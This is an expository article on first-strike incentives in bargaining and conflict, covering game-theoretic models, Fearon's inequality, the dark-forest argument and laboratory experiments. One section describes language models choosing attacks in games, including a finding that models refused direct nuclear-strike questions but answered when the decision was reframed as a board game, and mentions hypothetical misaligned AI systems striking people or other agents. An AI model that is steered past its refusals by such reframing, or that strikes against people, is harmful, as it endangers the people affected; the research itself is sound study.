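# First-strike incentives in bargaining and conflict involving AI agents

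## What a first strike is, and why it can tempt

A first strike is an attack on a party that has not yet attacked. Parties that deal with each other repeatedly, such as neighbouring states or business partners, may each be able to strike first. A party has a first-strike incentive when it expects to do better by attacking now than by waiting. Much of the theory dates from the late 1950s, when American strategists worried that a surprise attack might destroy the bombers and missiles that deterrence depended on. Economists and political scientists later extended the theory to wars in general and to bargaining. More recently, researchers have replaced one or both parties with AI agents.

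Suppose two neighbouring states trade with each other, and each earns something from the trade every year. Each year, or round, a state can *wait*, *attack* or *withdraw*. Waiting keeps the trade going. Withdrawing means closing the border, attacking nobody and living on what the state earns alone, which is its fallback payoff. A state that has been attacked can also *retaliate*, or do harm in return, if it still has the means. A first strike that leaves its victim unable to retaliate is a *disabling strike*.

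*First Attack, Final Offensive* (2026), a formal model of agents that can strike one another, defines an attack as any attempt to remove another agent's capacity, meaning its potential to remove the capacity of others. Weapons count as capacity, and so does a warning that would bring on someone else's strike. No attack in the model is certain to succeed. Most other work uses "attack" more loosely, for any move that harms the other side or takes from it, so whether the victim can still hit back is a separate question.

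The simplest motive for striking first is gain. The attacker wants what the other side has, and would attack even if it knew the other side was harmless. Two other motives come from fear. In a *preemptive* attack, the attacker expects the other side to strike very soon and wants to strike before it does. In a *preventive* attack, the attacker expects the other side to grow stronger and prefers to fight before that happens. Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, a survey of the formal literature, add that preemption requires at least a belief that striking first gives a military advantage. Without that belief, a state that expects an attack has no reason to hurry.

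Telling the motives apart in a real case is hard. The First World War is a standard example of preemption, in which each power mobilised in the summer of 1914 for fear that delay would let the enemy strike a decisive first blow. But the historian Fritz Fischer argued that Germany wanted territory and commercial expansion. The motive affects what could have kept the peace. Believable reassurance removes a preemptive motive, but it does nothing to stop an attacker seeking gain. It also does little to calm a state that fears how strong its neighbour will be in ten years, because the neighbour cannot bind itself to a promise that it will later be strong enough to break. Political scientists call this a *commitment problem*. The effect of weapons can also depend on fear. *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padro i Miquel, 2008) distinguishes "predatory" from "preemptive"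 incentives and finds that weapons reliably deter when both sides have complete information, but not when the two sides assess their situation differently.

### From prisoner's dilemma to assurance game

Game theorists summarize such a situation in a table of *payoffs*, numbers that show how much each party values each outcome after accounting for all its losses. A's payoff comes first in each cell below.

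| | B waits | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A attacks** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B waits, A gets 3 by waiting and 5 by attacking, so attacking is A's *best reply*, the move that gives A the most against a given move by B. If B attacks, A gets 0 by waiting and 1 by attacking, so attacking is again the best reply. Attacking is therefore *dominant*, meaning that it gives A more whatever B does. B faces the same payoffs, so both attack and each gets 1. This outcome is a *Nash equilibrium* because neither side can gain by changing its own move alone. Both would prefer the 3 they would get if they both waited, but that is not an equilibrium, because either side could get 5 by attacking instead. This is the *prisoner's dilemma*, named after two suspects who are questioned separately and each do better by accusing the other.

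If each state moves part of its forces out of reach of a surprise attack, a lone attacker no longer escapes unharmed, and its payoff falls from 5 to 2.6. The victim loses a little less, and its payoff rises from 0 to 0.6.

| | B waits | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 3, 3 | 0.6, 2.6 |
| **A attacks** | 2.6, 0.6 | 1, 1 |

If the neighbour waits, waiting now yields 3 and attacking only 2.6. If the neighbour attacks, attacking still yields more, 1 against 0.6. Neither move is dominant any longer, and the game has two equilibria, one in which both wait and one in which both attack. This is an *assurance game*, also known as a stag hunt after Rousseau's hunters, who all eat well if everyone helps to trap the stag, but may each chase a rabbit for fear that somebody else will. A player in this game has only a defensive reason to attack. The prisoner's dilemma gives a player offensive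 reasons as well, as Jervis (1978) noted when comparing the two games in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*.

Attack is no longer dominant because the payoff for attacking an opponent that waits fell from 5 to 2.6. Raising the victim's payoff from 0 to 0.6 would not have been enough on its own, but it does let A keep waiting when it is more suspicious of B. Let *q* be the probability A assigns to B being about to attack. Waiting is then worth 3(1 − *q*) + 0.6*q* to A, and attacking is worth 2.6(1 − *q*) + *q*. The two are equal at *q* = 0.5, so A waits as long as it thinks an attack is less likely than not. If the victim's payoff were still 0, A would attack once *q* passed about 0.29.

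*The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (Ellsberg, 1960) calls this break-even point the "critical risk". Ellsberg's formula is rougher than the one used here because it gives a striker the same payoff whether or not the other side is also striking. With the numbers above, it would put the critical risk at one in six. Ellsberg applied the idea to a proposal to station unprotected, slow-reacting American missiles in Europe. These missiles would have done little to make a Soviet first strike less attractive, because Soviet forces could have destroyed them on the ground. But they would have made an American first strike much worse for the Soviet Union. This would have lowered the Soviet critical risk, so Moscow would have needed less evidence of a coming attack to prefer striking. Missiles on submarines raise the other side's critical risk, because they survive a first strike but add little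 to the power to make one.

Jervis argues more generally that the easier a state is to destroy, the more reason it has to attack at the slightest provocation, while a state that can absorb a blow can let the other side move first and see what it does. After the Napoleonic Wars, for example, Britain was protected by the sea and could take a relaxed view of trouble on the Continent. Austria was surrounded by strong powers and claimed a right to interfere in other states' affairs before trouble reached it.

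### Fear of the other side's fear

In the assurance game, peace is an equilibrium and the outcome both sides like best, so we need to explain why either would expect an attack. The economist Thomas Schelling started from a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar with a gun. Both would prefer that the burglar leave. But the burglar may shoot first because he thinks the householder is about to shoot, or because he thinks the householder expects him to shoot, and so on. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether such fears can compound until two rational parties attack each other. The paper became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960).

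His answer is less alarming than his story, because fear does not gradually build on itself in his model. He took an assurance game in which each side gets 1 from peace, 0.5 from attacking alone, −0.5 from being the victim of a lone attack, and 0 from mutual attack. He then gave each side a known chance of attacking irrationally or by mistake. If that chance is 0.2 on each side, peace survives. If it is 0.8, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma and both attack. The switch comes at 0.5. Above that, the basic chance of attack is enough to make somebody shoot, so fears about the other side's fears are superfluous. Below it, both sides can see that the chance is too low to justify attacking.

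Schelling had to add nervousness, or its mechanical counterpart, a fallible warning system, to get a real spiral. Such a system can mistake a seagull for a bomber or fail to recognize a real bomber, and reducing one error makes the other more likely. A side that grows more afraid will require less evidence before it fires. This makes an accidental attack more likely, which gives the other side more to fear and a reason to require less evidence too.

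The assumption that each side knows the other's payoffs also matters a great deal. Baliga and Sjöström drop it. In their model, each side knows what losses it would suffer by attacking but not what losses the other would suffer by attacking, so neither can tell how easily fear would lead the other to attack. Both know how common each level of losses is, and that a few possible opponents have losses so low that they would attack anybody. A side with slightly higher losses would prefer peace but attacks for fear of those few. A side with still higher losses has both groups to fear, and the same reasoning applies at each higher level. If the uncertainty about losses is wide enough, and nobody is so averse to fighting that they would wait whatever happened, everybody attacks, even when the share of unconditional attackers is close to zero. Baliga and Sjöström call this the Hobbesian trap. They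 read Hobbes as thinking that most people would keep the peace if assured that others would, which is not a prisoner's dilemma. The result is extreme, and the presence of some unconditional peacekeepers could stop the cascade, but it makes Schelling's finding that small dangers stay small much less reassuring.

### What repetition adds, and what a disabling strike takes away

Parties who meet repeatedly can discourage a first strike by making their future conduct depend on what the other does now. Suppose A and B play the prisoner's dilemma above in every round, and each holds off until the other attacks, then attacks in every later round. A party that breaks the peace gets 5 instead of 3 in that round, but 1 instead of 3 in every round after it. If it attacks in the first of three rounds, it gets 7 in total instead of 9. Peace holds if the chance of a further round is always at least one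 half, because the expected later losses are then at least as large as the immediate gain. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, uses this idea in a model of diplomacy where states first bargain over which deal to adopt and then enforce it through a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

Whether repetition removes the temptation to attack depends on the *horizon*, meaning how many rounds the parties expect to play and whether they know which one is the last. In a known last round, nothing restrains an attack. Good conduct in the second-to-last round cannot change that, so nothing restrains an attack there either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. *The Shadow of the Future*, a teaching page from Game Theory 101, concludes that repetition solves the prisoner's dilemma, but it can do so only if the states involved do not know when their dealings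 will end.

The deterrent effect of future rounds also depends on the victim surviving the attack. The attacker loses 2 in each later round because of how the victim responds. A victim too weak to hit back may still be able to withdraw its half of the trade, which also reduces the attacker's earnings. If the attack eliminates the victim, it can do neither, and a long horizon may even favour striking if the survivor earns more alone than it did in partnership. *The Elusive Quest for Disarmed Peace* (Caro-Burnett, Galiani and Torrens, 2023) presents a repeated game in which states can invest in a technology that eliminates the rival, at a high or a low cost.

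Schelling thought the nuclear balance was stable only if neither side could use a first strike to destroy the other's ability to strike back. In an Old West gunfight, either man could kill the other before he returned fire, so shooting first was an advantage. If both men had been sure of living long enough to shoot back with steady aim, neither would have gained by shooting first.

### Two meanings of "AI agent"

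Researchers on this subject use "AI agent" in two very different senses. In the experiments, it means a language model that reads the description of a game and chooses a move. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google choose between "attack" and "do nothing" in each period. The prompt ranked the outcomes in the same order as the prisoner's dilemma above, without giving numbers. Any attack ended the game, so the victim never had a chance to retaliate. Chupilkin cautions that the models' behaviour reflects training data, instructions and prompting, and does not claim that it carries over to states.

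*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) had nine language models each advise a fictional nation on the final move of a ten-round contest, in which a nuclear launch eliminates the opponent. Several models refused to answer when the researchers asked them outright about using nuclear weapons, but all nine answered when the researchers presented the same decision as a move in an academic board game. A launch in that setting is evidence of how a model plays something presented as a game, but only weak evidence of what it would do with real weapons.

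The phrase also covers hypothetical future systems that could carry out a strike themselves, against people or against each other, including a *misaligned AI*, whose goals conflict with those of the people who own or oversee it. Research on attacks by such systems is mostly formal modelling, and its conclusions are conditional. *First Attack, Final Offensive*, for instance, works out what follows if agents have certain options and knowledge, without claiming that any agent behaves that way. The experimental evidence on AI agents and first strikes therefore concerns language models choosing moves in games. The case for expecting real strikes by or against more capable systems depends on whether the payoffs in the formal models are accurate.

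## When the option to attack destroys a bargain

War harms both sides, so two parties can usually find a division they both prefer to fighting. Suppose A and B both want a strip of territory worth 1. Each has an even chance of winning a war over it, and each would lose 0.1 from the fighting, whoever wins. War is then worth 0.4 to each, and both do better under any division that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6. These divisions are the *bargaining range*, and its width, 0.2, is the sum of what the two sides would lose from the fighting.

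Parties with such a range may still fight because they misjudge each other's strength or resolve, and each has reasons to bluff. But Fearon showed in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that full information would not always prevent war. If striking first improves the odds of winning by enough, at least one party would do better by attacking than by accepting any given division.

### Fearon's inequality

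Let A win with probability *pf* if A strikes first, and with the lower probability *ps* if B strikes first. War costs them *cA* and *cB*. They have agreed that A gets a share *x* and B gets the rest.

If A breaks the deal by attacking, it can expect *pf* − *cA*, so A keeps the deal only if *x* is at least that much. If B attacks, B wins with probability 1 − *ps* and can expect 1 − *ps* − *cB*. B therefore keeps the deal only if its own share, 1 − *x*, is at least that much, which means that *x* can be no more than *ps* + *cB*. A safe division has to satisfy both:

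*pf* − *cA* ≤ *x* ≤ *ps* + *cB*

Some *x* fits between these limits only if *pf* − *ps*, the difference that moving first makes to the probability of winning, is no greater than *cA* + *cB*, the total cost of the war.

Suppose the costs are still 0.1 each, and A wins with probability 0.6 if it strikes first and 0.5 if B does. A then needs at least 0.5, and B will let A have at most 0.6. A bargain is still possible, but the range is half as wide as it was without a first-strike advantage. If the probabilities are instead 0.7 and 0.4, A needs at least 0.6 and B will let it have at most 0.5, so no division is acceptable to both. B's own attack is worth 0.5, so the two sides together would need 1.1 from a prize worth 1.

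Peace would still be better for both, because they cannot both strike first. If A strikes first, the war gives A 0.6 and B 0.2, so both would prefer a division of 0.65 and 0.35. But B could get 0.5 instead of 0.35 by striking first, and it cannot commit to holding back. An outsider able to enforce the deal would solve this commitment problem, as would a binding treaty if the parties could sign it before either had a chance to attack.

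This result holds only if "first-strike advantage" means better odds of winning. Fearon considers two other meanings. If attacking rather than defending only reduces a state's losses from fighting, the bargaining range narrows but never disappears. If modern weapons make both total victory and total defeat more likely, war becomes more frightening to states that care mainly about survival, and the range may widen.

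Fearon doubts that the extreme case, with no safe division, has caused many wars. European leaders in July 1914 held strong views about the value of striking first, but they had lived at peace with the same military technology until that month. They began to worry about losing the first strike only late in the crisis, and they also saw political disadvantages in attacking first. He thinks it more plausible that first-strike advantages make other causes of war worse by narrowing the range of safe divisions. With *pf* at 0.65 and *ps* at 0.5, for example, A must get between 0.55 and 0.6, so an equal split is no longer safe. If the parties cannot divide the territory finely, or each is bluffing about what it would accept, they may well fail to agree on a division within so narrow a range.

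Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, derives a similar condition in a game where the parties bargain round after round. A side that makes an offer instead of attacking gives the other side the chance to strike first, which in effect shifts power against the side making the offer. If war destroys a fraction *d* of the prize, no division is safe once (*pf* − *ps*)(1 − *d*) exceeds *d*. For example, if war destroys a fifth of the prize, no division is safe when striking first rather than second raises a side's probability of winning by more than 0.25.

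Powell derives the same formula for preventive war between patient states, with the expected long-term loss of power in place of *pf* − *ps*. But in Fearon's account, a declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, and it may not fear an attack at all.

### What patience can and cannot do

Repeated dealings could enforce a bargain that nothing else enforces, if an agent that attacks now would lose enough later. Game theorists weigh later losses against present gains using a *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the present value of a payoff of 1 in the next round. A low discount factor may reflect impatience or a high chance that there will be no next round.

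Suppose peace gives each side a payoff of 3 a round, while a strike ends the relationship and gives the striker 5 once and nothing afterwards. With a discount factor δ, permanent peace is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ), which is at least 5 if δ is 0.4 or more. More generally, Chassang and Padro i Miquel show that if any attack ends the game and both sides know all the payoffs, peace is an equilibrium exactly when a strike is worth no more than permanent peace.

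If the striker earns *r* in every round after the strike, the minimum discount factor for peace becomes 2/(5 − *r*).

| Striker's payoff in each later round | Discount factor that peace requires |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 |
| 2.5 | 0.80 |
| 3 or more | none is high enough |

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the long fight corresponds to a payoff of 1 a round. A striker that disables its victim may keep getting 5 every round. Permanent peace at 3 a round can't match that, however patient the parties are, because patience also increases the weight of the striker's future gains.

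Fearon makes the same point with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer peace to an open gunfight. A strategy such as tit for tat, which answers cooperation with cooperation and attack with attack, doesn't work here because a dead gunslinger can't retaliate. Fearon concludes that in such a case repetition cannot make cooperation possible, no matter how long the interaction could last.

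Doubt about whether the other side will stay peaceful makes peace harder to keep, even when the striker gains nothing later. Chassang and Padro i Miquel suppose that each side gets a slightly inaccurate private signal of how much peace is worth. Neither can be sure that the other's signal is high enough to keep it from attacking. Let *F* be the payoff from attacking alone, *W* the payoff when both attack, and *S* the payoff from being attacked without attacking. Peace between equals then requires *F* + *W* − *S* to be less than the value of permanent peace. They find that this stricter condition applies even as the errors in the signals shrink toward zero.

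With 5, 1 and 0 for these payoffs, permanent peace must be worth more than 6 instead of 5, and the required discount factor rises from 0.4 to 0.5. If the victim could save 0.6 from the attack, the required discount factor would fall to about 0.44. So the victim's payoff affects how patient the parties must be to keep the peace, even if nobody ever attacks.

The parties' weapons also matter. A weapon that hurts the victim far more than the striker can make peace less stable, because a party that waits too long stands to lose more. Chassang and Padro i Miquel suggest that guns may have this effect in some civil wars. Nuclear arsenals large enough to ruin both sides deter attack, because moving first is little better than moving second. Unequal strength can also help, because a much stronger side has little to fear from a surprise attack and a much weaker side has little to gain by launching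 one. But the weaker side must keep enough weapons to make conquest unattractive.

### When the victim may be able to hit back

A real strike might not disable its victim. The example in the rest of this part and the next uses invented payoffs and is not a finding from the literature. All payoffs are averages per round over a long relationship, so a lasting advantage counts in full.

Let *q* now be the chance that a strike disables its victim. If it does, the striker gets 5 and the victim gets 0; otherwise, the victim retaliates and both get 1. Both also get 1 if they strike at the same time, and each gets 3 if neither strikes. Striking a peaceful party has an expected payoff of 5*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + 4*q*, which exceeds the peace payoff of 3 only if *q* is above 0.5. The game is the prisoner's dilemma in this report's first table when *q* is 1, and the assurance game in the second table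 when *q* is 0.4.

When *q* is below 0.5, a party strikes only out of fear that the other will. At *q* = 0.4, as in the assurance game, it strikes only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to strike. The table shows how this threshold depends on *q*.

| Chance that a strike disables | Payoff from striking a peaceful party | Striking beats waiting if the expected chance of attack is above |
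|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 94% |
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 2.2 | 73% |
| 0.4 | 2.6 | 50% |
| 0.45 | 2.8 | 31% |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 0% |

The threshold falls slowly at first and then very fast. Raising *q* from 0.1 to 0.2 hardly changes it, but raising *q* from 0.4 to 0.5 removes all tolerance for suspicion. Parties near the bottom of the table could therefore go to war over a small error in estimating what a strike would do.

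Protecting only one side's forces makes both sides more patient. Suppose A can still disable B with probability 0.4, but B's chance of disabling A falls to 0.1. Waiting is now safer for A because it would probably survive an attack, and B has less to gain by attacking. Both thresholds rise from 50% to 80%.

Theorists disagree about whether fear alone would lead rational parties to attack. Fearon finds it far-fetched that two states would fail to settle on peace if both preferred it and had only to coordinate. Powell (1989), in *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, describes games that are completely stable despite first-strike advantages. In the Hobbesian trap of Baliga and Sjöström, however, fear does lead rational parties to attack. Talking may not get them out of the trap, since an unconditional attacker would send friendly messages too, but it can still bring peace between those most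 averse to war if such attackers are rare. A side can also leave its army visibly unmobilised, which is more convincing than a message but disastrous if the other side turns out to want war.

### Leaving instead of striking

Besides striking or waiting, a frightened party may be able to withdraw and live on its fallback payoff. If *q* is still 0.4, the payoffs are those of the assurance game, and the party puts the chance of an attack at 60%, striking is worth 0.4 × 2.6 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.64 and waiting is worth 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 1.56. The party therefore strikes unless it can leave safely and get more than 1.64 on its own, in which case leaving is best.

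A party with a somewhat better fallback would never strike out of fear. Striking beats waiting only when the party thinks the chance of attack is above 50%. At 50%, both are worth 1.8, and striking is worth less as the chance rises. A party with a safe fallback worth more than 1.8 will therefore wait or leave, whatever it expects the other side to do. Peace is worth 3, so the fallback can be well above 1.8 without giving the party a reason to leave a relationship that is going well.

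All of this assumes that leaving is safe. If the other side's attack would catch a departing party as easily as one that waits, leaving with a fallback of 2 is worth only 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 1.16. With any fallback below 3, leaving is then worse for the party than waiting unless it is certain of an attack, because leaving gives up the benefits of peace without avoiding the attack. The party must again choose between waiting and striking, and at a 60% chance of attack it strikes. Leaving with a fallback of 2 is still the best choice if fewer than about 43% of attacks would catch a departing party.

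Announcing a departure can also provoke an attack. A partner that expected 3 a round from continued peace had no reason to strike for 2.6. Once it learns that the relationship is about to end, it compares striking with its own fallback instead. If that fallback is worth 2, it gains by striking while the other party is still within reach. It would now strike at any *q* above 0.25, whereas *q* had to exceed 0.5 when it expected the relationship to continue. A party that can leave quickly and without notice is therefore much safer than one that has to negotiate its exit.

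### Challenges that the other side can concede

Many aggressive moves, such as occupying disputed land, leave the victim to decide whether to fight. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) models this as a game between two players who each hold part of a territory. Both decide at the same time whether to *challenge*, which means sending troops to occupy a larger share. A player who challenges cannot back down. Challenging also harms the challenger, for example through sanctions or lost goodwill, and only the challenger knows how large that harm is.

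If neither player challenges, the border stays where it is. If both challenge, they fight at their normal odds. If only one challenges, the other can concede the land or fight for it. In that fight, the challenger's chance of winning is higher than normal by an amount called the first-mover advantage. The winner of any fight takes the whole territory, and both players bear the cost of fighting.

A challenger claims the largest share of the territory that the other player would concede rather than fight. Suppose the players are equally strong, the value of land is proportional to its area, and the first-mover advantage and the cost of conflict are both 0.1. The other player can expect 0.5 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.3 from fighting, so the challenger can claim 0.7 of the territory without a war. If the first-mover advantage rises to 0.2, the challenger can claim 0.8. Baliga and Sjöström find that a larger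 first-mover advantage makes conflict more likely, because each player has more to gain by challenging and more to lose by letting the other challenge.

They also ask whether a player becomes more or less aggressive when it expects aggression. The answer depends on which is larger: the gain in land from challenging a passive neighbour, or the gain from not having to respond from the weaker position when the neighbour is also challenging. The table compares these gains for two equal players who each start with half the territory. For illustration, the value of land is taken to be the square root of the share held, so the first half is worth much more than the second. Each gain is shown before subtracting what the player loses by making the challenge.

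| First-mover advantage | Cost of conflict | Gain from challenging a challenger | Gain from challenging a passive neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| 0.35 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| 0.35 | 0.6 | −0.10 | 0.29 |

When conflict does little damage and the first-mover advantage is large, a player gains more by challenging an aggressive neighbour than a passive one, so aggression encourages more aggression, as in the assurance game. This happens because a large advantage increases both the possible loss and the possible gain, and people mind losing land they hold more than they enjoy gaining the same amount.

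When conflict is very costly, the comparison reverses. If both players challenge, they go to war, so a player that expects a challenge prefers to concede, while one that expects passivity is tempted to take everything. This is the game of *chicken*, named after a contest in which two drivers race towards each other to see who swerves. Baliga and Sjöström's 2017 draft of *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* shows that, when the players are equal and the cost of conflict is above a certain threshold, one player's aggression always discourages the other's. Below that threshold, it does so only while the first-mover advantage is small. In the square-root example, the threshold is about 0.21.

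Raising the cost of conflict can make it more likely. As conflict gets costlier, each player will concede more to avoid it, so challenges become more profitable and both players are more likely to make one. In the model, the risk of conflict between equals rises with its cost until a player facing a challenge would give up the entire territory. Beyond that point, further increases in cost make conflict less likely. Baliga and Sjöström suggest that this may explain why there were so many provocations during the Cold War despite the danger of nuclear war. Khrushchev, for instance, supported the Cuban revolution, apparently convinced that the United States would back down if faced with an accomplished fact.

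Conceding plays much the same role here as safe withdrawal did above, because it always lets a player avoid war. Baliga and Sjöström note that their result for high costs depends on this. If players feared surprise attacks that led automatically to war, high costs combined with a large first-mover advantage could again make each player respond to expected aggression with aggression. The calming effect they find for high costs therefore applies to land grabs and ultimatums, but much less clearly to disabling strikes.

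### Third parties, seen and unseen

The prospect of an outsider stopping the fighting can make an attack more or less likely. Chassang and Padro i Miquel consider peacekeepers who arrive only after a delay. If both sides know all the payoffs, expecting peacekeepers makes an attack more likely, because the attacker keeps its early gains and escapes the long war that would have punished it. If the sides are unsure of each other, expecting peacekeepers also makes it less dangerous to wait. This second effect can outweigh the first, and it does when the victim of a first strike would otherwise fall further and further behind. When the victim can retaliate well enough to close the gap, only early intervention helps, and late intervention can make an attack more likely.

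An outsider that neither side knows about can also influence the decision. The *dark forest* argument, named after a novel by Liu Cixin, holds that a civilization that detects another should strike it at once. *First Attack, Final Offensive* tests this reasoning in a model that could apply equally to civilizations in space and to autonomous agents on an open computer network. Ten of the sixteen earlier treatments it examines assume that everyone who might act is already known.

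The model drops that assumption. A deciding agent has located one other agent nearby and wants only to survive as long as possible. It can keep striking the other agent, collaborate with it, or do neither, and it sticks to its choice. It can never be certain that it has found everyone. An unseen agent may attack the deciding agent, help it, or strike the agent it has located, and may be responding to what the deciding agent did, after a delay that depends on distance. Nobody attacks the deciding agent in the first time step.

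The case for striking looks strongest against a known aggressor. In one example, the located agent will attack in every step after the first, and each attack has a 99% chance of success. A strike against it has a 90% chance of success, and the deciding agent has a 90% chance of surviving each step apart from attacks. Over three steps, the deciding agent can expect to be present at the start of 2.63 steps if it strikes and 1.91 if it doesn't, an advantage of 0.72 steps, provided that no unseen agent acts.

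But an unseen agent might attack anyone who strikes and protect anyone who does not. In the worst case, this would make striking worse by almost 0.9 steps. If the chance of that case is *w*, striking is sure to remain better as long as 0.72 × (1 − *w*) is at least 0.9 × *w*, which gives a limit on *w* of about 0.445. The paper proves that such a limit is below one half for every course of action and any located agent, unless the deciding agent has observed that the alternative would destroy it. The limit for striking shrinks as the agent looks further ahead, in this example to 0.398 over six later steps and 0.039 over two hundred.

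These limits are the highest probabilities of unseen agents acting at which striking is better *whatever else* the agent believes. Above them, whether striking is better depends on the agent's other beliefs, so it needs a view on who else may exist and how they would react. The paper therefore recommends neither striking nor holding back, and the same kind of limit applies to advice to collaborate.

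The limits depend heavily on what unseen agents can do. The limit falls to 0.039 because an unseen agent might help and make survival almost certain in each step. If no unseen agent would help, the limit over two hundred steps is 0.474. Over six later steps, the limit rises from 0.398 to 0.768 if no unseen agent is close enough to respond before the fifth. If there are no unseen agents, the result depends only on the facts about the located agent, as in Fearon's inequality and the examples above.

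A strike might also protect the striker from a third party. In another of the paper's examples, a strong unseen agent is planning to attack the deciding agent without its knowledge. If the deciding agent strikes its neighbour, it reveals itself to a weak attacker, which reaches it before the strong one does. The strong agent then expects to gain less from attacking, because its target may already be gone, and it chooses another target. On average, the striker is present at the start of 4.87 of the seven steps, compared with 1.97 if it had neither struck nor revealed itself. But this works only for certain combinations of strength, distance and alternative targets, none of which the agent can know when it decides.

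## People in laboratory first-strike games

Experimenters have tested whether fear alone makes people strike first by having participants, mostly students, play first-strike games for modest sums of money. In most of these games, a striker pays a fee and takes nothing from the victim, so gain cannot be the motive. The results also provide a baseline for judging how language models play.

### A single chance to strike

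Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi introduced the *preemptive strike game* in 2013. Two strangers at separate computers each start with 1,500 yen and see a button. If neither presses it within a minute, both keep their money. If someone does, the first to press pays 100 yen, and the other loses 1,000 yen and cannot retaliate, as in Chupilkin's experiment with language models.

*Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi, 2017) reports that almost half the players pressed a button to strike when both players in a pair could do so. When only one player in each pair could strike, one in 26 did. Those players had as much reason to strike out of spite but no attack to fear, so fear probably explains most of the strikes in the two-sided game.

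Simunovic's thesis, *The Preemptive Strike Game*, describes waiting as clearly the choice that earns the most. That is true if the other player waits. But if each player is equally likely to be first when both press, pressing earns more on average once the chance that the other player will press exceeds about 18%. With half the players pressing, a player could expect 1,175 yen from pressing and 1,000 from waiting. The strikers' fear was therefore justified, even though everyone would have earned more if nobody had pressed. In *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict*, Mifune, Hizen and colleagues (2016) compare the game to a stag hunt, where the best choice also depends on what the other player does.

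Later experiments used different sums. The table gives the same break-even point for each of them, next to the share of players who pressed.

| Year published | Payoff if neither strikes | Striker's payoff | Victim's payoff | Pressing pays if the expected chance of attack is above | Share who pressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 1,500 yen | 1,400 yen | 500 yen | 18% | almost half |
| 2016 | 500 yen | 400 yen | 100 yen | 40% | about 40% |
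| 2017 | 1,000 yen | 900 yen | 500 yen | 33% | 19% |

In the 2017 experiment, too few people pressed to make pressing worthwhile, and in the 2016 experiment the two choices were worth about the same. The break-even point does not predict how many people will strike. Players in 2016 had to think an attack more likely than players in 2017 did before pressing was worthwhile, yet they pressed about twice as often. The size of the possible loss may matter more. A victim lost half of the starting money in 2017, two thirds in 2013 and four fifths in 2016. But the experiments also differed in other ways, and in a second 2013 experiment, which used the original game, the rate of pressing was only about 30%.

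Players' own reports in 2017 also suggest that they struck out of fear. On a seven-point scale of how much they had worried that the other player would press first, those who pressed averaged 5.5 and those who waited averaged 3.7. Of the 34 who pressed, 17 said they would have been happier with peace than with a successful strike, 12 were indifferent, and only five would have been happier with a successful strike. However, they answered after the game, so some may have been justifying what they had done. The experimenters had also grouped players by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky, and players struck members of their own group and the other group at exactly the same rate.

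The 2016 experiment also included teams of three. Lone players struck about as often against a team as against another lone player, although Mifune and colleagues had expected people to strike more often against teams. Teams struck about twice as often against a lone player as against another team. A team had more to lose in total, 1,200 yen compared with 400 for a lone player. It may also have expected a lone opponent to strike out of fear, which is the fear of the other side's fear that Schelling described. If so, the team was wrong, because lone players were no more aggressive towards teams than towards each other.

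People sometimes strike even when they have nothing to fear from the other player. In *The Emotional Mechanisms of Interpersonal Preemptive Behavior*, 57% of players struck when both could do so, and 32% struck when the other player was harmless. The experimenters then added a button that players could use to protect themselves from loss. When both players could strike, 46% chose protection, 41% waited and only 13% struck. Many people who seem aggressive when they can only strike or wait may just want to be safe.

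### Many rounds with a disabling strike

Players who make only one decision can't learn whether to trust each other. Abbink and de Haan (2014), in *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, had pairs of players build up earnings over many rounds. In any round, either player could "deactivate" the other. The victim lost everything earned so far, earned far less from then on and could never deactivate the striker, so striking first brought safety but no money.

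People who cared only about money, and knew their opponent did too, would never strike in this game. The experiment had four versions to separate the effects of spite, fear of spite and trust. A spiteful player would strike even a harmless opponent, while a player who fears spite would strike only an opponent who might strike first, and should become less likely to do so as trust grows. Abbink and de Haan found no pure spite but a strong fear of it, which led as many as 80% of players to strike. Mutual trust reduced hostility considerably.

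Players were thus defending themselves against a motive that hardly anyone had. The long horizon could not deter a disabling strike, and each peaceful round added to what a victim would lose. But each one also gave both players some evidence that the other meant no harm.

### Weapons, secrecy and trade

Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019), in *Arms Races and Conflict*, extended the game so that a player needed weapons to strike successfully. They paired 228 students at Monash University in Australia for 13 rounds. In each of the first twelve, a player earned between AU$1.70 and AU$3.40 from a lottery and could buy one "rocket" for AU$1, ready for use in the next round. A strike cost AU$1.50, and its effect depended on who had more rockets:

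- If the striker had more, the strike disabled the other player.
- If both had the same number, it disabled both.
- If the striker had fewer, it disabled only the striker.

A disabled player lost all past lottery earnings, received only a tenth of later ones and could no longer strike. The experimenters called the rockets "tokens" and never mentioned war.

Many players both bought rockets and struck, although neither makes sense on payoffs alone. A strike in the last round costs money and gains nothing, and working backwards from there rules out rockets and strikes in every earlier round.

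| Version of the game | Pairs in which someone struck | Average spending on rockets per player |
|---|---|---|
| Each player sees the other's rockets | 13 of 29 (45%) | AU$7.22 |
| Rockets are hidden from the other player | 3 of 29 (10%) | AU$7.60 |
| One player starts half a rocket ahead | 21 of 30 (70%) | AU$2.43 |
| Half-rocket lead, and the players can trade | 7 of 26 (27%) | AU$3.27 |

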